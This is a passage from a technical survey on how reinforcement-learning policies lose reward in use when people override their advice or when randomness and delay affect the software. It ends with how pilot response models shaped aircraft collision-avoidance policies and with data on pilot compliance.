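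In the machine maintenance problem, this threshold is 88% if technicians never repair anything unless told to. Below it, the ordinary policy's regret, meaning the share of the best achievable return that it loses, can reach 13.34%. If technicians do repair a broken machine without being told, regret is at most about 4%, and about 0.5% or less once adherence is above 35%. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet found that regret also depended on people's habits in a simplified treatment problem with three drug doses. Ignoring adherence led to regret of up to 6.52% if the default was always the low dose, 0.97% if it was the medium dose, and almost zero if it was the high dose.

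They recommend that practitioners carry out an adherence-robustness analysis before deployment, computing the policy's effective return across all adherence levels, ideally for several plausible habits, and comparing it with the returns of the best advice and of no advice. Low adherence levels deserve attention, since merchants in one field experiment they cite overrode 71% of recommendations.

### Giving no advice

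*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds a "defer" action, in which the aid gives no advice and the person follows their own policy. This would add nothing to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, where recommending the person's usual action has the same effect. Chen and colleagues define adherence differently, as the total probability that the person takes the recommended action. If a skilled player would make a certain move 95% of the time unaided but has an adherence level of 90% for it, recommending the move makes it less likely, so the aid does better to defer.

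That may be an artefact of the definition, but there is a more ordinary reason to stay silent, since constant advice is annoying. Chen and colleagues represent this by subtracting a penalty $\beta$ from the reward for every recommendation. They prove that the resulting policy gives advice only when that recommendation, followed by the best advice from then on, is worth at least $\beta$ more than leaving the person alone for the rest of the episode. Users who find it hard to choose $\beta$ can instead set a budget, such as an average of three recommendations per episode.

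They tried this on a version of the game Flappy Bird, in which simulated players steer a bird across a 7-by-20 grid, collecting stars and avoiding walls. One player chased stars and the other focused on avoiding walls. With a penalty of 0.3 stars per recommendation, the aid gave the star-chaser almost no advice until walls appeared. It gave the cautious player little advice in the stretch with many walls and few stars.

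### Estimating acceptance during use

Developers rarely know the adherence level in advance. Dieckow and Murena's assistant starts with a range of guesses about the user's acceptance and habits, and updates them after every decision by Bayes' rule. At each step it draws several possible users from its current beliefs, finds the best advice for each, and picks one of these suggestions at random. If it suggests $\hat a$, the probability of seeing the user take action $a$ is

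$$\theta\,\mathbf{1}\{a = \hat a\} + (1-\theta)\,\pi_H(a \mid s)$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the user did what the assistant suggested and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a technician would repair a certain machine 20% of the time without advice, and an assistant starts with equal probabilities that her acceptance rate is 80% or 20%. The assistant recommends a repair. The probability that she repairs the machine is then 0.84 if her acceptance rate is 80% and 0.36 if it is 20%. If she repairs it, the probability that her acceptance rate is 80% rises from 50% to 70%. If she waits, it falls to 20%. But if she would have repaired the machine anyway, she would do so at either acceptance rate, so her action provides no information about which is correct. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe this as a censorship problem. If people nearly always agree with the assistant in logged data,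 the reason may only be that it recommends what they already do.

Dieckow and Murena have tested their assistant only with simulated users, in a grid world where the users were attracted to some landmarks and repelled by others. On a map with strongly repellent zones, and at acceptance rates up to 30%, it did much better than advice designed for users who always obey. It did as well as an assistant that was given the user's parameters from the start.

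They also varied the error in the assistant's estimate, and performance was worst when it greatly overestimated acceptance. Overestimating is not worse in every problem. In their two-step example, an assistant that assumes 75% when the truth is 25% loses 0.0625, while one that assumes 25% when the truth is 75% recommends going left and loses 0.1875. More generally, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that advice designed for a given adherence level earns at least as much if the true level is higher. An underestimate can therefore miss possible gains but cannot leave people worse off than with no advice, whereas an overestimate can. To avoid that harm, a designer needs only a valid lower bound on adherence.

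The learning algorithm of Chen and colleagues instead starts by assuming full adherence. It keeps an optimistic upper estimate of adherence for each recommendation and lowers it as rejections accumulate. This optimism makes the aid try recommendations it would otherwise never learn about, but early users receive the advice that can do harm. The guarantee is also loose. The number of episodes in which the advice is suboptimal by more than $\epsilon$ grows at most in proportion to $H^2S^2A/\epsilon^2$, for $H$ steps, $S$ states and $A$ actions. Without constants and logarithms, this comes to about 24 million games for the Flappy Bird grid with a tolerated error of one star. An optimistic start suits a simulator or a low-stakes application with very many users better than it suits a hospital. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (2023) deals with the harder case in which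 the aid has to learn the environment as well as the adherence level.

### Adherence that varies

A single fixed adherence level $\theta$ is the easiest of the model's assumptions to relax. Doctors may, for example, override an aid more often when a patient is critically ill. If adherence depends on the state, the problem is still an ordinary MDP. If adherence varies in an unknown way but never falls below a known minimum, advice designed for that minimum achieves at least the return it would if adherence were always at the minimum. When the minimum is zero, this guarantees only the return people would get without advice.

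More changes if acceptance depends on what the aid recommends. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, model a person who first thinks of their own action $a$ and then switches to the recommended action $a'$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta_2(\hat Q(a') - \hat Q(a))}}{1 + e^{\beta_2(\hat Q(a') - \hat Q(a))}}$$

where $\hat Q$ is how good each action looks to that person and $\beta_2$ is how sharply they respond to the difference. With $\beta_2 = 1$, they accept advice that looks better by 2 about 88% of the time and advice that looks worse by 2 about 12% of the time. People who misunderstand the problem will therefore tend to reject the advice they most need. De Peuter and Kaski had their assistant infer the person's goals and biases as it went along. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing an inventory, it did better than an assistant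 that ignored the biases.

The problem can still be an MDP in this case, but the result about one-off decisions no longer holds. Suppose the usual treatment is worth 0, a radical one is worth 10 and a modest one is worth 6. If doctors accept the radical recommendation 20% of the time and the modest one 80% of the time, and otherwise give the usual treatment, the expected values of the two recommendations are 2 and 4.8. The aid should recommend the modest treatment even though the radical one is better and this is a one-off decision.

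People may also follow advice partly. A driver told to brake hard may brake a little, which is neither the recommended action nor what the driver would have done unaided. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) replaces $\theta$ with a general response model, which gives the probability of each human action for each recommendation and context. Designers of aircraft collision warnings use pilot response models for a similar purpose. If the response depends only on the current state and recommendation, the problem is still an MDP. However, the guarantee against harm no longer holds, because recommending someone's usual action may not produce it. Adding an option to defer to the person restores the guarantee, provided that people left alone behave as before.

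The hardest case is when people's willingness to follow advice depends on the advice they have already received. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) models patient engagement explicitly because engagement affects which intervention is best. In one of Dieckow and Murena's experiments, acceptance decayed exponentially, and an assistant that could choose to make no suggestion saved its suggestions for critical states. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet expect that a full model of how trust and advice influence each other would be intractable in complex problems and would probably be wrong about why people reject advice.

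### Rejections that come in runs

The formula for the effective return assumes that people decide independently at each step whether to follow the advice. Suppose instead that a quarter of users follow all of it and the rest follow none. In the two-step example, the first group earns 1 and the second earns 0.5, for an average of 0.625. With independent decisions and the same 25% acceptance rate, the average was 0.4375. Users earn 0.5 without the advice, so it helps on average in the first case and harms in the second, even though a quarter of users accept the first recommendation in both.

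Suppose each user follows either all of the advice or none of it during an episode, and $\theta$ is the share who follow it. The average return is then $\theta$ times the return of the advice plus $1-\theta$ times the unaided return, so the ordinary optimal policy is the best advice at every adherence level and needs no adjustment for partial adherence. Real users are probably somewhere between this case and deciding independently at each step. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet leave random adherence that persists over time as an open problem. Predicting whether a policy will do harm therefore requires knowing both the average override rate and whether the same people keep rejecting the advice within an episode.

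### Habits that nobody has observed

The model must also specify what people do when they reject the advice. If engineers can only narrow this down to a set of plausible policies, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show how to compute the advice with the best worst-case return over that set. The computation stays efficient if the uncertainty in each state is separate from the uncertainty in other states. However, the advice is no longer guaranteed to improve on what a particular person would have earned unaided, because advice designed for people with bad habits can mislead someone who already decides well.

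Records of unaided work may not help much. In both worked examples, the harm depends on what the person does in a state they never reach on their own (the second choice in one, State 2 in the other), so the records would contain no examples of it. Engineers would have to guess what people do in those states, or observe them there, before they could compute the adherence-aware policy.

### People who know more than the aid

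So far rejections have been random or mistaken, but a doctor may also reject a recommendation because she has information that the aid lacks. Suppose there are two treatments, and the aid recommends the right one for 80% of patients. A doctor who recognises the other 20%, and rejects the advice only for them, treats everyone correctly. A doctor who rejects 20% of the recommendations at random is right 68% of the time. Both have an adherence level of 80%. Making the first doctor follow every recommendation would lower her success rate to 80%, so the result that more adherence never hurts does not hold here. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet acknowledge that private information lies outside their model.

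*Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) shows that such information can be valuable even when the person uses it badly. In its simulated example, a physician sees a patient's hormone level, mood and economic situation, while an automated agent sees only the hormone level. The agent has a complete model of how the patient responds to treatment but still does no better than choosing at random, and the physician does worse. An agent that sees both the hormone level and the treatment the physician intends to give does better than both. In the extreme case, if a physician always chose the wrong one of two treatments, an agent could treat every patient correctly by doing the opposite.

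Zhang and Bareinboim prove that an agent loses nothing by ignoring the physician if her decisions depend only on things the agent also observes. Otherwise, her intended action may contain information that the agent can't learn from its own observations, however long it trains. If the hidden factors affect only the current decision, its reward and the next observed state, adding the intended action to the state makes the problem an ordinary MDP again. For a decision aid, this would mean asking the physician what she plans to do before showing her the recommendation.

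## Simulation experiments with randomness and delay in the software

A policy can lose reward in use even if everyone follows its advice, and researchers can study that loss in simulation, without people.

### Four kinds of variation

Randomness is easiest to handle when it is present in both training and use. If machines wear at random rates in the simulator and in the plant, a policy can learn which action has the best average result. Like every other policy, it will still lose some reward to bad luck.

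Randomness that is absent from training is harder to handle. If a sensor drops readings in the plant but never did so in the simulator, the policy was not trained on missing readings. Engineers can add the fault to the simulator if they think of it. Otherwise they can only make the policy cautious or have it detect unfamiliar conditions.

Timing can also be random. An order for a spare part might go through in a minute or in a day. A policy can learn to allow for this if the delays occur in training and its input shows which of its earlier actions are still pending.

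Software can give different results from the same inputs. A program on a shared server might rate the same vibration recording as normal on one run and worn on the next. If each result is an independent draw, a policy can treat the variation as ordinary randomness. If the cause persists, such as a server that is overloaded all morning, recent results help predict later ones, and a policy that receives them can do better. *STORI* (Barsainyan, Lim and Liu, 2025) describes such hidden causes as missing state variables. A larger neural network can't make up for them, though a history of observations can help. This variation also makes a single test unreliable, which is one reason to repeat runs in a human study.

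### Memorised action sequences

In a deterministic simulator, the same actions from the same starting point always produce the same result. A program can therefore score well by repeating a sequence of actions that worked once, without using its observations. The Atari 2600 console had no source of randomness, and neither did the original Arcade Learning Environment, the software researchers use to train agents on Atari games.

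In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) used an algorithm called the Brute to demonstrate the problem. It stores the action sequences it has tried in a tree, follows the best one so far, and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier evaluation, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

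Their remedy was "sticky actions". At every time step, there is a 25% chance that the environment repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A memorised sequence with 20 changes of action then runs exactly as stored only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of the time. An agent that reacts to the screen can correct for a late action. Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network. These are average scores near the end of training:

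| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Machado and colleagues concluded that sticky actions substantially affected only the Brute, although a third method, which used hand-designed features, lost 18–19% in Asterix and Space Invaders.

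They trained each algorithm from scratch with sticky actions, so these scores do not show what happens to a policy trained in the deterministic game and then frozen. They also reproduce an earlier experiment by Hausknecht and Stone that comes closer to testing this. Agents that had memorised sequences did much worse once the games became slightly random. Agents trained with some random disturbances did worse in the deterministic games but held up better in the random ones.

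An agent that copes with sticky actions may not cope with other kinds of randomness. Barsainyan and colleagues modified four Atari games and trained two agents that learn a model of the game. In one version of Breakout, the ball sometimes bounces off a brick without destroying it. Such random events reduced performance in Breakout to 15% of the baseline. The decline was smaller in Boxing, where a player can retreat and recover from a mistake, as the theory of compounding errors would predict. The 15% figure is rough because each condition had only three training runs and one agent's baseline score was 61 with a spread of 42. Some of the decline may also have been unavoidable, because the random events can make the game harder for any policy.

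### Mistaking luck for skill

Some offline methods fail even when the randomness is the same in training and in use. One popular approach treats reinforcement learning as a prediction problem. A Decision Transformer, for example, learns to predict the next recorded action from the preceding states and actions and from the return that followed. In use, an engineer sets a high target return, and the model produces the actions that came before such returns in the data. With unlimited data, its policy is

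$$\pi(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\pi_D(a \mid s)\,p(R \mid s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \pi_D(a' \mid s)\,p(R \mid s,a')}$$

where $R$ is the target and $\pi_D$ is the policy that produced the data. What matters here is how often an action led to exactly $R$, and the action's other results play no part.

Suppose the choice is between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble that returns 10 one time in twenty and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.5. If the data contain 1,000 episodes of each, about 50 of the gambles returned 10. Every episode with a return of 10 was a gamble, so a return-conditioned model with a target of 10 always gambles. Q-learning averages over all 1,000 gambles and takes the certain reward. More data would not help the return-conditioned model, because the proportions would stay the same.

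A target of 1 would solve this example, but lowering the target does not always work. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives a case with three equally common actions. One always returns 1, and another returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. With a target of 1, the model chooses the risky action a third of the time, and its average return is −0.17. A maintenance log could cause the same problem, since the cheapest episodes may include many in which a technician put off a repair and the part happened not to fail.

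Paster and colleagues prove that these models can reliably reach a target only if the target is independent of the environment's randomness. Their method, ESPER, groups episodes so that an episode's group does not depend on luck. It then replaces each episode's return with its group's average return. In the example above, every gamble would get the label 0.5 and every safe choice the label 1.

The paper tests this on a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where the maximum score is 1. The Decision Transformer scored 0.57, conservative Q-learning 0.70 and ESPER 0.81. Increasing the data from 250,000 to 5 million frames did not improve the Decision Transformer. In Connect Four against an opponent with random lapses, ESPER scored 0.99 and conservative Q-learning 0.61. The paper gives both 0.8 and 0.2 for the Decision Transformer, so it is unclear whether it did better or worse than conservative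 Q-learning.

*Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control* (Helson, Alizadeh and Giovanidis, 2026) compares three methods in a simulated mobile phone network with three base stations and five moving users. At each step, the policy adjusts how strong a signal a user needs to connect to each station. The training data were 500 episodes from an expert policy and 500 from a half-trained one. The methods were the Decision Transformer, conservative Q-learning and a Critic-Guided Decision Transformer, which also learns to estimate an action's expected return. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches the expert.

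| Condition | Decision Transformer | Critic-Guided | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users move within a small area | 95.1 | 95.6 | 94.6 |
| Users move widely | 81.5 | 83.0 | 84.8 |
| Users move widely, half the expert data removed | 59.9 | 67.9 | 81.4 |
| Users move widely, signal fades at random | 47.7 | 80.4 | 94.0 |

Each score is an average over 30 test runs. When users moved widely, the standard deviation was between 47 and 66, which gives a standard error of about 9 to 12 points, so chance could easily explain the gaps of up to three points in the second row. The 46-point gap under fading is more than two and a half times its standard error, if the runs were independent. Removing half of the half-trained policy's episodes instead left the Decision Transformer at 81.7, which fits the explanation that it needs enough expert data to offset lucky episodes from a worse policy.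 Helson and colleagues scaled the scores under fading to a different expert, so Conservative Q-learning's higher score in that condition does not mean that fading helped.

### Disturbances that the training data lack

Video-call software has to keep estimating how much data the connection can carry. In *Streetwise Agents*, Soni, Das and colleagues (2024) used implicit Q-learning to train a policy for this on logs of Microsoft Teams calls. They tested it on emulated networks that lost packets or changed speed. Each policy made 30 test calls per network, and a program scored the video quality from 0 to 5.

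Their method, Streetwise, keeps the frozen policy but adjusts its actions. A second neural network learns to reproduce typical five-step sequences from the logs. Its error on the most recent sequence, $\rho$, measures how unfamiliar the situation is. The adjusted action is

$$a' = a + \alpha\,\rho\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. The gradient $\nabla_a Q$ points towards actions that the learned value function rates more highly, so the action moves further in that direction when the recent data look stranger. The method depends on value estimates for unfamiliar situations, which is where offline learning tends to overrate actions.

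On one network with random packet loss, Streetwise raised the quality from 2.59 to 3.05, so the original policy's regret there was at least 0.46. On one network that lost packets in bursts, Streetwise and the original policy both scored 2.37. Streetwise also raised the quality from 3.19 to 3.60 on a stable network, so the original policy was probably suboptimal even without disturbances, and better handling of them cannot explain all of the gains. Soni and colleagues also tried the method on simulated robots in a fluid whose viscosity kept changing, with mixed results. One hopping robot's score fell from 69 to 60, though both figures varied widely between runs.

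### Delay

In an ordinary MDP, the state doesn't change until the policy has chosen its action, but in practice it can change while the policy computes or a person hesitates. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) models this with an environment that advances at fixed intervals and applies a fallback, usually doing nothing, if no action has arrived in time. Delays can arise in observing the state, choosing the action or carrying it out, but *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) notes that only their total matters for the decision.

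Delay does the most harm in combination with randomness. Derman, Dalal and Mannor (2021), in *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*, illustrate this with two states and two actions. The action that matches the current state pays 1 and the other pays nothing. At every step, the state switches with probability $p$, which is at least one half, whatever the policy does. If actions take effect $m$ steps late, the best fixed rule earns an average per step of

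$$\frac{1 + (2p-1)^m}{2}$$

If the state always switches ($p = 1$), the rule can predict it perfectly and delay costs nothing. With $p = 0.9$, the state becomes harder to predict as the delay grows. A policy trained without delay does worse still at some delays, because it always chooses the action that matches the state it sees:

| Delay in steps | Best fixed rule | Policy trained without delay |
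|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

With a delay of one step, the policy loses 0.90 per step, of which 0.80 is regret. With a delay of ten steps, it loses 0.45 per step, but none of that is regret because no rule does better at that delay. Delay can also become harmful at a threshold. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (2023) constructs a problem in which a certain delay is harmless, but one more step of delay gives every policy a 50% chance of missing the best action.

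The standard remedy is to add pending actions to the state. If observations arrive $\Delta$ steps late, the policy receives

$$x_t = (s_{t-\Delta},\, a_{t-\Delta},\, \ldots,\, a_{t-1})$$

which is the last state it observed and every action since then. As *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, older states and actions would add nothing, so the problem is an ordinary MDP again. The drawback is its size. A machine with ten states and two actions has 320 augmented states with a delay of five steps and 327,680 with a delay of fifteen. In a maze experiment by Derman and colleagues, this method ran out of memory at delays above fifteen steps. They instead predicted the state in which the action would take effect, with a learned model in the maze and in simple physical tasks, and with the game simulator itself in Atari games. This did better than ignoring the delay or augmenting the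 state in 39 of 42 experiments, but 24 of the 42 used Atari games and so did not test a learned model.

*Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization* (Zhan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested policies that were trained on data without delay and then run with delay. On a simulated hopping robot, with delays of up to 16 steps, implicit and conservative Q-learning scored between 2 and 13, where 100 is an expert's score. The paper's new method, which learns to predict the current state from the same data, scored between 72 and 114. Most of the shortfall was therefore regret, and removing it required no data recorded with delay. The method requires the delay to be known, and it did worse on a simulated running robot, where its score fell from 47 with a delay of four steps to 6 with a delay of 16.

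Language models that reason before acting have the same problem, because reasoning takes time. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to play Frogger and Snake, with each game paused until the model moved. They then let the game advance after a fixed number of tokens, the word fragments a model generates. When they cut that number from 400 to 50, the model lost at least 97% of its reward.

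In Snake at 50 tokens, the original policy's average reward was 0.02. Training in real time raised this to 0.55, and showing the model new observations while it was still reasoning raised it to 0.60. Starting with a slow game and gradually speeding it up during training raised it to 0.85. The original policy's regret was therefore at least 0.83. A model that Schneider and colleagues trained to act without reasoning was unaffected by the time pressure, but its reward was low at every speed.

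A person's hesitation also adds delay. If a technician takes two days to respond to a recommendation, the augmented state has to include the pending recommendation, or the aid may recommend a second order for the same part. A pending recommendation is less informative than a pending action because the technician may still reject it. The state also has to include how long the technician has had the recommendation, since the chance of acceptance may change with time.

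### Domain randomisation

Engineers often do not know exactly how the software will behave in use. With domain randomisation, they vary the simulator's properties during training, such as its friction, noise or delay. The policy then maximises its average return over all these versions:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[J_\xi(\pi)\right]$$

where $\xi$ is one setting of the simulator and $p$ is the distribution from which the engineers draw it. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes a training method for robots that draws the delay at random, so that the policy can tolerate varying computation times.

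The drawback is that policies become more cautious, as a variation on the worn-part example shows. A new part still costs 30 this week or 20 next week, and a breakdown still costs 100. Suppose the ordering software sometimes delays an order by a week. A delayed order still arrives in time if it was placed this week, but not if it was placed next week. Waiting therefore costs 20 without a delay and 100 with one. If the probability of a delay is $q$, the average cost of waiting is $20 + 80q$, so it is better to order this week when $q$ is above 12.5%.

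If half the orders in training are late, the policy learns to order early, which costs 30 every time. If only 5% of orders are late in use, waiting would cost 24 on average, so the policy's regret is 6. A policy trained without delays learns to wait. If half the orders are late in use, waiting costs 60 on average, so that policy's regret is 30. Randomising delays in training therefore risks a small regret to avoid a larger one, but only if the engineers choose a sensible range. A policy that is given the durations of recent orders could avoid some of the cost by ordering early only when the system is slow.

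Randomisation can also make learning harder if the conditions are too severe from the start. In Schneider and colleagues' experiment, real-time training without the gradual increase in speed gave much worse results at the highest speed. Randomisation does not protect against disturbances that nobody thought to include, either.

### What experiments without people leave out

Some results about random software also apply to people. Barsainyan and colleagues' formula for unreliable actions has the same form as the one for a client who sometimes rejects advice. An environment with 25% sticky actions is equivalent to a user who follows advice with 75% probability and otherwise repeats the previous action. An agent that can handle sticky actions could therefore handle such a user, if the user decides independently at each step.

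Sticky actions are equally likely after good and bad decisions, but a person may stop following an aid that has just made an obvious mistake. People may also react to the effects of a delay. If the picture freezes during a video call, someone might turn off the camera, which changes the load on the network, or hang up, which ends the episode. Soni and colleagues' test calls had no participants who could do this, and their quality scores were predictions of what people would perceive.

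Simulations also cannot show how long people will hesitate. Engineers can base the simulator's delays on measured response times, but people may respond faster or slower to the new policy's advice if it is easier or harder to judge.

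## Simulated pilots and the design of aircraft collision warnings

Airliners carry a warning system that tells the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The pilots decide whether to follow this instruction, called a resolution advisory (RA), and they may respond late, weakly or not at all. The designers of the newest system modelled the pilots' behaviour and the random motion of the aircraft, then computed a policy offline.

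### From rules to a computed policy

The current system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), follows rules. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the main steps. TCAS extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines. If they would soon pass too close, it projects a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after exactly five seconds and then accelerates at a constant rate. It chooses the direction that gives more separation, and then the gentlest advisory in that direction that gives enough separation.

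Pilots do not always behave this way. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS told one crew to climb, but they descended because an air traffic controller had told them to. The other crew followed TCAS and also descended. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) says that TCAS could have prevented the collision if it had recognised that the first crew was not complying and told the second to climb instead.

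The newer system, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a table that gives the expected cost of each advisory in each situation. Its designers compute the table by dynamic programming, a method that solves an MDP whose transition probabilities and rewards are known. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (Stroeve, 2023) describes this as offline reinforcement learning for a completely known system.

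The calculation works backwards from the moment when the aircraft would meet horizontally. At that moment, the cost is 1 if they are within 100 feet of each other vertically and 0 otherwise. With $k$ seconds left, the expected cost of action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$J_k(s,a) = C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} J_{k-1}(s',a')$$

where $C$ is the immediate cost of issuing or changing an advisory. The transition probabilities $P$ include the pilot's response, so the assumed pilot affects every entry in the table.

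Kochenderfer and colleagues give a simplified example using a model where pilots always take exactly five seconds to respond. The best policy for this model issues no advisory in the last five seconds before a collision, because it would come too late to help. A pilot who could have reacted in two seconds therefore gets no warning during that time. When the model allows for immediate responses, the policy warns closer to the moment of collision.

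### How the simulated pilot responds

In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer (2011) compared policies designed for a predictable pilot model with policies designed for two models in which the pilot's response is random. The state in their MDP includes the advisory on display and the advisory the pilot is following, if any.

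When the first advisory appears, a random pilot has a 1/6 chance of starting to follow it immediately, and the same chance in each later second until they respond. The average delay is five seconds, as in TCAS, but a third of pilots have not responded after five seconds, and 13% have not after ten. If the advisory changes, the chance becomes 1/4 per second, for an average delay of three seconds. Because each chance stays constant from second to second, the model does not need to record how long an advisory has been displayed.

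The two random pilots differ in what they do before they respond to a changed advisory. In the "linear" model, the pilot stops following any advisory. In the "quadratic" model, a pilot who was following the old advisory continues to do so with probability 3/4 each second. The models are named for how the number of pilot states grows with the number of advisories, with 13 states in the linear model and 49 in the quadratic one. The quadratic pilot is more dangerous when an advisory reverses, since they may keep flying the wrong way. The policy for this pilot therefore issues reversals in more situations, to leave more time for them.

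The other aircraft accelerates vertically at random throughout, and so does the pilot's own aircraft unless the pilot is following an advisory. A near-collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, carries a penalty of 1. The penalty is 0.01 for a first alert or a reversal, and 0.009 for a stronger version of an advisory.

In flight, the system cannot directly observe whether the pilot has started to comply, so it estimates this from the aircraft's vertical speed, $v$. Its probability for each pilot state $s'$ at time $t$ is

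$$b_t(s') \propto p(v_t \mid v_{t-1}, s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s,a)\, b_{t-1}(s)$$

The sum is the response model's prediction, and the first factor corrects it with the new speed reading. Suppose the model gives a 1/6 chance that the pilot has started to descend, and the new reading is ten times as likely if they have as if they haven't. The probability then rises to 2/3. The system weights the costs in the table by these probabilities and picks the advisory with the lowest expected cost.

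Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer illustrate this with an encounter in which the computed policy advised a descent and strengthened the advisory two seconds later, before the pilot had reacted. The aircraft passed 441 feet apart vertically. With TCAS, the first advisory came six seconds later than with the computed policy, and a near-collision followed.

The estimate covers only what the pilot is doing now. The assumed chance of a response stays at 1/6 per second even if the pilot has ignored the advisory for half a minute, whereas Dieckow and Murena's assistant lowers its estimate of a user's acceptance rate after rejections.

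### Testing each policy with each pilot

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer then tested the policies, and TCAS, on half a million simulated encounters with each kind of pilot. A statistical model based on nine months of radar data generated the encounters. These are the near-collisions per 100,000 encounters:

| Policy | Predictable pilot | Linear pilot | Quadratic pilot | Encounters with an alert |
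|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built for the predictable pilot | 5.78 | 14.0 | 9.31 | 11.5% |
| Built for the linear pilot | 5.86 | 7.19 | 6.45 | 12.9% |
| Built for the quadratic pilot | 7.28 | 7.86 | 6.73 | 13.0% |
| TCAS | 11.3 | 26.9 | 20.6 | 47.5% |

The policy built for the predictable pilot had 8.2 more near-collisions per 100,000 encounters with the linear pilot than with the pilot it was built for. At least 6.8 of these were avoidable, because the policy built for the linear pilot had only 7.19 with that pilot. The standard error averaged 10.08% of the estimate across all measures in the test. If that average applies here and the runs were independent, the gap of 6.8 is more than four standard errors. Near-collisions are much rarer than alerts, so their relative errors are probably larger than average, but even if they were twice the average, the gap would exceed two standard errors.

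Making a policy robust to a random pilot barely reduced safety. With the predictable pilot, the policy built for the linear pilot had only 0.08 more near-collisions per 100,000 encounters than the policy built for the predictable pilot, far less than the standard error. The simulated pilot did not have to be exactly right either. Each policy built for one random pilot did about as well with the other random pilot as the policy built for that other pilot.

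The robust policy's main drawback was more alerts, which rose from 11.5% to 12.9% of encounters. With the predictable pilot, reversals also rose from about 28 to 60 per 100,000 encounters. With the linear pilot, the robust policy issued about 1,400 more alerts per 100,000 encounters and prevented 6.8 near-collisions, or about 200 extra alerts for each one prevented. The cost function treats one near-collision as equal to only 100 alerts. The robust policy also strengthened fewer advisories, but its total cost was still about 2% higher than that of the policy built for the predictable pilot, a difference that could be due to chance.

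The cross-test therefore shows a clear gain in safety, but no gain in the return that the policies were built to maximise. One possible reason is that the encounters came from radar data, while the policies were optimised for simple random accelerations. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer did not compare the policies at equal alert rates, so some of the gain in safety may come from warning more often.

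### What pilots have done in recorded encounters

These models can be compared with radar recordings of real pilots' responses. In *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, Londner and Moss (2018) analysed 80,955 recordings from 2008 to 2016, mostly from around large US airports. They included encounters in which the first TCAS advisory was to climb or descend, normally at 1,500 feet per minute. They counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached at least 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds.

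By this definition, pilots complied 56% of the time. In the random-pilot models, which allow for delay but almost no refusals, about 95% of pilots would have responded within 15 seconds.

Londner and Moss used a Bayesian network, a graph showing which variables depend directly on which others, to find what predicts compliance. They found five predictors: whether the advisory opposed the aircraft's current vertical motion, whether the two aircraft were approaching parallel runways, whether the advisory was to climb or descend, the horizontal distance between the aircraft, and the current vertical speed.

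Pilots complied with 29% of advisories that opposed their current motion. When they were also approaching parallel runways, they complied with only 7%. To comply, they would usually have had to abandon a landing, often with the other aircraft in sight. Pilots who were already descending towards a parallel runway at 500 to 1,000 feet per minute, with the other aircraft less than a nautical mile away, complied with more than 99.9% of advisories to descend. They would probably have continued to descend anyway, so Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's censorship problem also affects the overall compliance rate of 56%.

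European estimates of pilot compliance differ widely. According to Stroeve, EUROCONTROL's *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022) covered 1,176 advisories. Eight seconds after a first advisory, pilots had ignored it or done the opposite in 10% of cases, or 27% if the advisory was to climb or descend. In another 31% of cases, they had responded too weakly. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, by the air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA, describes a EUROCONTROL study in which pilots followed only 38% of advisories correctly and went the opposite way in 34%. Stroeve also cites a survey of 3,800 pilots whose answers implied that pilots did not follow about 11% of advisories. Different definitions probably explain much of this variation, and pilots may also remember their own responses as better than they were.

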